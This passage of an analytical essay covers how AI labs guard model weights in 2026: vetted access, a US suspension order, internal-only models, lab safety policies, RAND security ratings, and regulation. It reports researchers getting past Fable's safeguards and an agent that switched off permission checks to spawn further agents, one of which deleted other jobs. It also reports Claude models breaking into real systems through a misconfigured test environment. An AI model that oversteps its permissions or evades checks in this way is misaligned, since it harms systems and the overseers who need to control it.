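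Three days later, Anthropic admitted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the policy "carries real costs" with customers. The company eased the policy within three months, announcing in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) a system, designed with more than 100 customers, that stores the data in cloud storage the customer controls. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could again use Fable with no stored data. On November 23, Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026) reported that business customers could now keep their prompts and answers on their own servers.

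This is a reasonable compromise for an honest bank that worries about thieves using its account. It may work less well against a dishonest customer, because that customer would be storing the evidence against itself. Anthropic says researchers linked to hostile states have already abused its no-storage agreements to avoid scrutiny.

### Who gets which model

A lab can also limit leaks by choosing who may use a model at all. Anthropic has tried several arrangements, and they differ in how much they protect the weights. The last two columns of this table are inferences from how each arrangement works:

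| Release | Who can use it | Copies of the weights | Outside connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| General (Fable 5) | The public in supported countries | Thousands | Open to the internet, partly through cloud companies |
| Vetted organisations only (Mythos Preview) | A small group | Far fewer needed | Known customers only |
| Vetted organisations, beside a general release of the same model (Mythos 5) | A small group gets the less restricted version | No reduction | No reduction |
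| Internal only ("Model 2") | Staff and the lab's own agents | Depends on internal use | None for customers |

#### Mythos beside Fable

In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of organisations that defend important software against hackers. A group that small needs few servers, and the lab can refuse connections from anyone not on its list. The model's weights could therefore stay in a few places.

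That changed in June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to the vetted group. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic continued the arrangement in November, when *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited cybersecurity and biomedical organisations to apply for Mythos. Vetting limits who can use the model's most dangerous abilities through the API, but it doesn't reduce the number of copies of the weights, and a thief who took them from any Fable server would in effect have Mythos.

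Vetting seems to discourage distillation. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, while the generally available models attracted millions of requests a day. But vetting an organisation doesn't vet everyone who works there, and an outsider with an employee's stolen password could use the less restricted version.

To protect the weights too, a lab would have to give the public a different model that lacks the dangerous abilities even with its safeguards removed. Anthropic was closer to this in the spring, when the best model available to the public was an Opus model. But ordinary customers want the better model for coding and office work, and the reasoning skills that make it good at those tasks also help with hacking.

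#### The June 2026 suspension

In June, the US government briefly restricted who could use Anthropic's models. On June 12, three days after the launch, it ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order by letter.

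Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. It then trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

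Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the government lifted the order on June 30, according to Fortune (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days in which American customers had also lost access. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI had also been asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

An order like this reduces the number of users and, at least while the model is off, the number of connections. It does little to protect the weights unless the lab also deletes copies from its servers, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it did. The ban on foreign employees could have reduced the risk from insiders, but it would also have shut out some of the engineers who look after the model. The episode also shows that labs are far from being able to serve some nationalities and not others at short notice.

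#### Models that stay inside

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* describes Model 2, which seems more powerful than Mythos and which Anthropic has no plans to release. The company told Axios that it regularly trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to sell. Staff use Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, work by agents and producing training data.

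Keeping a model in-house ends distillation through the API and removes the need for servers near customers. The lab can run the model in its most secure buildings, and it can set a much lower egress cap because most of the output stays inside. However, the lab gives up the revenue from selling access, and outsiders have fewer chances to find the model's faults.

But heavy internal use still requires many copies. Suppose that each of the lab's agents writes 50 tokens per second around the clock, and that each server holds one copy of the weights and writes 6,400 tokens per second, as in the earlier example:

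- 10,000 agents: 500,000 tokens per second, or about 80 servers
- 10 trillion tokens of training data in a month: 3.9 million tokens per second, or about 600 servers
- one million agents: 50 million tokens per second, or about 7,800 servers

The first two together need fewer than 700 copies, few enough to fit in one or two well-guarded sites, compared with 12,500 for a public service on 100,000 accelerators. With a million agents, the lab would have more than half as many copies as the public service, even with no customers. The agents would also need access to the lab's code and research systems, so the lab would have to guard many internal connections instead of public ones.

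## What labs have promised, what they have reached, and who pays

A lab mostly decides for itself how well to guard its best model's weights, whether it sells the model to everyone or keeps it for its own staff. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written and published a policy that calls for stricter protection as models become more capable, but each lab can change its own policy.

### Three policies side by side

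The table shows Anthropic's policy as of 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers in scope | Criminal hackers, activists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states using new methods | No fixed list | Those that match a RAND level, from SL2 to SL4 |
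| What triggers stricter protection | Dangerous abilities, such as real help with making biological weapons | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement | Set thresholds for dangerous abilities, with the highest level for automating AI research |
| If the lab falls short | It explains the remaining risk in a public report | No release of a "High" model; development of a "Critical" one stops | A response plan, which may include a pause |

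Google DeepMind's policy is the easiest to compare with RAND's scale. Under it, a model that could seriously help someone build a biological weapon needs only SL2, which is meant to defend against opportunistic professionals, while a model that could fully automate AI research needs SL4, the first level meant to defend against states. These are minimums, and Google may well protect its models better.

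OpenAI's policy lists kinds of protection, such as access management and outside audits, without promising to stop any particular class of attacker. That makes compliance hard to test, because even a theft by a foreign intelligence service wouldn't show that OpenAI had broken its policy. OpenAI has the firmest written rule for its most dangerous models, but it may relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly risky model without comparable safeguards, provided it first confirms the change in risk and announces the decision. Google DeepMind likewise wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopts its own measures may depend on whether other developers do the same.

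Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, takes such policies seriously but not literally. If a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the lab to change the threshold or find another way around it. He also expects labs to act with care when a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. Anthropic's policy has the longest public record of revisions, so it best shows how a promise changes once it becomes expensive to keep.

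### How Anthropic's promise narrowed

Anthropic uses its own scale, the AI Safety Levels (ASL), and defines ASL-3 separately from RAND's SL3. In the policy's first version, from September 2023, ASL-3 meant that criminals were unlikely to steal the weights and that states could not do so without significant expense. A 2024 rewrite limited the state attackers covered by ASL-3 to those that attack many companies at once with standard methods, excluding states that specifically target Anthropic.

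Anthropic switched the standard on in May 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 new controls. Besides the early limits on outgoing data, three stand out:

- **Two people for every access.** An employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. A thief who takes over one employee's account therefore can't get in with it alone.
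- **Approved software only.** Staff computers refuse to run any program that isn't on a list. Anthropic says this stops less sophisticated malware.
- **Reviewed code.** Some changes to sensitive code need extra reviewers, and every change to it needs a cryptographic signature. Claude helps to review routine changes so that engineers don't have to wait as long.

None of these controls reduces capacity for customers, because an engineer may wait for a colleague's approval while the servers keep producing tokens at the same speed. The isolation needed to stop a state is much more expensive, and Anthropic wrote only that it may "eventually" have to move the weights to air-gapped networks. It also still had to remove exceptions and bypasses from its controls. About 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the 5 to 10% range the standard expected.

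Anthropic narrowed the policy again that same month, days before the standard took effect. The earlier version counted employees among the attackers Anthropic would stop. The new one covered only "basic" insiders, who can't get into the systems that process the weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, who can get into those systems and are best placed to steal the weights. The two-person rule still hinders them, though two colleagues could work together, or one could mislead the other. The argument over whether cloud technicians count as insiders arose from this definition.

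In its 2025 policy, Anthropic said it left out the strongest attackers because it expected tests to confirm that the model wouldn't make them much more dangerous. This made sense for Opus 4. The main worry was that the model could help people with a basic science education make weapons, and states already have trained scientists. The same attackers are still out of scope, but the reason is much weaker for the models of 2026, whose skill at hacking and AI research would be useful to any intelligence service.

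Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It drops the requirement in earlier versions that Anthropic automatically stop training or releasing a model until the matching safeguards were ready. In its place, Anthropic now publishes a risk assessment every three to six months. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), estimates how much risk the company adds to what other developers already create, and how much risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices.

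According to ai.rud.is, the second report, from August 2026, puts sophisticated insiders and states with new methods of attack out of scope for weight security, and says that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, meets the standard of defending against them. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic called its security for models at or above the level of Opus 4 not good enough and said it was investing heavily to improve it.

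The controls had become stricter by then. Staff with powerful cloud accounts have to prove their identity again every hour, and the system rejects sensitive commands from unapproved networks. But the August report describes an incident on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. An employee whose AI use nobody monitored gave an agent an open-ended task, and outdated instructions caused it to start more agents with permission checks switched off. Anthropic found out because one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Nobody stole anything, and Anthropic has since added blocks that would very likely have prevented the incident. An agent that had quietly copied files instead might have gone unnoticed for longer.

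Anthropic also expects the pressure to grow, and it gives three reasons. It keeps adding computing power from providers with uneven security. Attackers' abilities are improving faster than its defences. Its identity checks and measures against distillation also make it harder to copy a model through the API, which makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. A lab that tightens customer access without strengthening its servers may therefore push some attackers towards stealing the weights.

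These changes gave the public more information but removed a commitment. Mowshowitz was sceptical of the risk reports at first but now values them because Anthropic reveals alarming things that it could have kept quiet. He also notes that the trust that helps oversee the company could have asked for an outside review of the August report but didn't.

### What the reviews of December 2026 found

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. According to Faisal, the rating came from two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the US National Security Council and has researched security at both companies, told the paper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) gives the same rating, but its source is the Financial Times article. Reuters said it couldn't verify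 the report.

Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair because many of the most important controls can't be seen from outside. Without access, for example, an assessor has to rely on interviews and documents to judge whether the two-person rule has exceptions. This makes the rating less certain, but it doesn't show that the rating is too low, because the lack of access could have hidden weaknesses as easily as strengths.

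Anthropic's documents also suggest a level just below SL3. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders who have real access, but Anthropic's policy doesn't promise to protect against people who can reach the systems that process the weights. Anthropic may still protect against many of them in practice. On this point, its published standard requires less than SL3, regardless of what RAND's assessors were able to see.

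OpenAI is harder to assess because its policy doesn't name any attackers. Google DeepMind wasn't included in the reported ratings. The Washington Times (2024) quoted Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI as saying that security was "far lower" at labs without resources like Google's or Microsoft's. In response to the firm's findings, Google DeepMind said it took security seriously. Google may be ahead of the other two, but the evidence is one consultant's opinion from more than two years ago.

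A lab can also fall behind on RAND's scale without changing anything. RAND described its attackers in 2024 by their staff, time and money, and AI lets a small team do more with all three. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude. There were three of them, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026), while RAND's third class of attacker has ten experienced professionals. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, says they were working under a programme that invites outsiders to look for flaws. The break-in doesn't show that three people could have stolen a model, because stealing weights takes much more than getting into the company. But it does suggest that defences designed against criminals in 2024 may be too weak in 2026.

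### Has anyone stolen a leading model?

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a leading closed model. The known leaks are still the older ones that RAND counted, of models from Meta and Mistral. The lack of confirmed state thefts is only weak evidence that the danger is exaggerated.

A state that steals a model has every reason to keep quiet, since the lab would otherwise change its defences and the victim's government might retaliate. Suppose there was a 10% chance that some state had taken a leading model in the past year, and that only one such theft in five would become public in that time. Hearing of no theft should then lower the estimate to

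(0.10 × 0.8) ÷ (0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90) = 8.2%

A year without a publicly reported intrusion therefore changes the estimate very little. It would change the estimate much more if labs reliably detected intrusions and disclosed them, but there are reasons to doubt that they do either.

In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key, and used models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this access lasted several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and closed it within 90 minutes. The contractors could use the models but never had access to the weights. The case is still a discouraging test of detection, because these were ordinary contractors without state backing.

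Anthropic was also slow to notice what its own models were doing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems to a misconfigured test environment run by another company. Mowshowitz notes that models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and that Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search its records. Test environments get less attention than the servers that hold the weights, so a theft from those servers would probably have a better chance of setting off an alarm, though only the labs know how much better.

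Friendly hackers have found most of the serious holes so far. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #192* that testers got into Anthropic's Slack, its internal chat system, through flaws in other companies' software. Chat messages would help an intruder steal research ideas more than weights, but they can also show who has access to what. Since these testers found a way in, it would be surprising if no hostile group had found one.

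The law does little to make thefts of model weights public. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a theft of weights to the state only if it leads to death or injury. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to report stolen weights to the European Commission, but those reports aren't public. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 that a hacker had got into an internal discussion forum, and the public learned of it more than a year later from The New York Times.

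Stock market rules may do more to make labs disclose a theft. A company listed in the United States generally has four business days to disclose a cyberattack once it decides that the attack matters to investors, though the government can delay disclosure for national security reasons. Anthropic filed for a listing in October 2026. Stolen weights would surely matter to investors, but the rule helps only if the company notices the theft.

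### Who pays for security, and who pays for a theft

A lab bears the burden of protecting its model, through slower research, idle chips and lost customers. But if a state steals the model and uses it to attack hospitals or power grids, most of the damage falls on people who had no say in how well the lab guarded it. Economists call this kind of harm to others an externality, and expect companies to spend too little on preventing it.

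Suppose a security measure costs C per year and lowers the yearly chance of theft by d. A theft would cost the lab L and everyone else H. The measure is worth its cost to the lab if C is less than d × L, but to society as a whole if C is less than d × (L + H).

At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic earns about $68 billion a year. Take a measure that costs 5% of this, or $3.4 billion, and lowers the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 5%. It pays for Anthropic only if a theft would cost the company more than $3.4 billion ÷ 0.05 = $68 billion, a full year's revenue. If a theft would cost Anthropic $20 billion and everyone else $100 billion, the measure would be worth:

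- to Anthropic: 0.05 × $20 billion = $1 billion a year
- to everyone together: 0.05 × $120 billion = $6 billion a year

Anthropic would then lose $2.4 billion a year by doing what is best overall. Nobody knows the true chances or damages, so these figures only illustrate how large the gap could be.

A lab has its own reasons to prevent theft, since its weights are its most valuable asset and cost an enormous amount to produce. But how much it loses depends on who the thief is. A criminal group might publish the weights or sell them to anyone. Other companies could then offer the same model at a lower price, and the lab's income from it could collapse. A foreign intelligence service would probably keep the weights secret. The lab would still have its copy and its customers, and might never notice a difference in its accounts.

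Self-interest should therefore lead a lab to protect itself well against criminals and corporate spies, but much less well against states. This is close to what Anthropic promises in its policy and to what the December reviews reportedly found at both companies. The match doesn't prove that incentives are to blame, because states are also much harder to stop, and that technical difficulty would produce the same pattern. Anne Neuberger, the former deputy national security adviser, said that the labs could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to". She sees a mismatch between how they talk about the risk and what they spend on security. If she is right that there are affordable steps the labs haven't taken, technical difficulty alone doesn't explain why.

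A state might also pass stolen weights to its own companies, which would hurt the lab's sales. This gives the lab a stronger motive to protect the weights, but a limited one, because those companies can already learn a good deal by distillation and a stolen model is outdated within months. Fear of embarrassment, lawsuits and new regulation probably matters more, especially for a company about to go public.

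#### Moving first

Competition makes the problem worse. A lab that isolates its servers while its rivals don't will lose customers and research time to them. It also buys less safety than it pays for, because a thief can take a similar model from someone else. Suppose that three labs have equally good models, each with a 10% yearly chance of theft, and that better security would cut this to 1%:

| Labs that improve | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
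|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| One | 20% |
| All three | 3% |

A lab that acts alone pays its full share of the cost but removes less than a third of the danger. It may remove less than that, because the risks in the table are assumed to be independent, whereas a determined attacker who fails at one lab would try the next.

Labs sometimes argue that they can't slow down for security because China would catch up. Harris called this reasoning "an illusion". He has a point, because a lead is worth little if the rival can copy the model. The labs' argument is stronger against measures that slow research a lot and stop few thieves, but it is a poor reason to neglect measures that barely slow research, such as making two people approve access.

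According to Mehta, Rosen thinks that reaching a higher level could slow the development of the companies' models, because they would need to isolate systems from outside networks, control their supplies more strictly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. She also wants the government to help by sharing its security expertise and secret assessments of the threat. Those assessments could tell a lab which of its employees a foreign agency is trying to recruit, information the lab can't buy or find in public sources.

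The labs themselves now ask for common rules. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called on governments to require developers, the companies that host and run models, and even users to secure the systems they control. Anthropic says it supports a coordinated and verifiable approach to the pace of AI development partly because security has to mature faster than models' abilities. These positions fit the table above, because a rule for everyone removes the disadvantage of moving first. They are also convenient, because a company that asks for a law can keep its current practices until the law arrives.

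### What could change the balance

RAND wrote in 2024 that sufficient security would need far more investment than labs were on course to make. Several rules and programmes could push labs further, but most are voluntary or stop at about the security level labs have already reached.

| Measure | What it asks for | Whether it binds |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's draft on AI data centres | Attention to known threats in each part of the site | No |
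| RAND's SL3 | Protection against criminals and insiders | Only if a contract or law refers to it |
| White House accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | No, the commitments are voluntary |
| American defence purchasing | Security requirements for AI that the Pentagon buys | Only on its suppliers, through their contracts |
| EU AI Act | "Adequate" security for the most capable models | Yes, with fines |
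| Shared or state-funded sites | Moving some models into a guarded building | No, unless a contract requires it |

The draft by Guo and Tomlinson at NIST is guidance. A careful operator can use it to learn where to look, but NIST cannot fine anyone who ignores it. Customers or insurers often later require suppliers to follow such documents.

SL3 would be a useful minimum because it is specific enough for an auditor to check and within reach of the leading labs. Requiring it would force labs to deal with insiders who have real access, which is where Anthropic's promise falls short. But it would do little to stop state attackers. Both companies are reportedly close to meeting it, so the requirement might change more at smaller developers than at the two that most need protection from governments.

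Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before they have a standard to apply. Those standards will determine whether the auditors test the protection of weights, and against which attackers. An auditor with access to the servers could settle Anthropic's complaint about RAND within weeks. The public would benefit only if the auditor also published a rating, which needn't reveal any particular weakness.

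Purchasing rules have more force than guidance because a company that fails them loses the sale. The American defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop security requirements for the AI it buys, including protection against theft. A lab could meet them by building a separate, well-guarded service for the military and leaving its other servers unchanged. That would protect the government's data, but not the weights if the same model also ran on thousands of ordinary machines. To protect the weights, the rule would have to cover every copy of a model the government buys, including those that serve other customers.

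The EU's AI Act has the most legal force of these measures and is the only one in the table that binds every leading lab. It requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the model and the buildings that house it, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those that don't. But the act requires only "adequate" security. The code of practice that explains it sets a minimum of guarding against insiders and outside attackers without state backing, and lets companies decide which other attackers to expect. For now this amounts to roughly SL3, though the Commission could read "adequate" more strictly for a model that states badly want.

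Stopping state attackers costs so much more than stopping other attackers that rules alone may not be enough to make labs do it. A government could pay for one or two isolated sites and let several labs use them for their most dangerous models. This would spread the cost over the people who benefit, and the state could add guards, vetted staff and warnings about particular spies. But holding several companies' best models would make such a site the most attractive target in the industry. Labs would also have to trust rival engineers working at the same site, and if the government owned the site, it could more easily decide who may use the models there.
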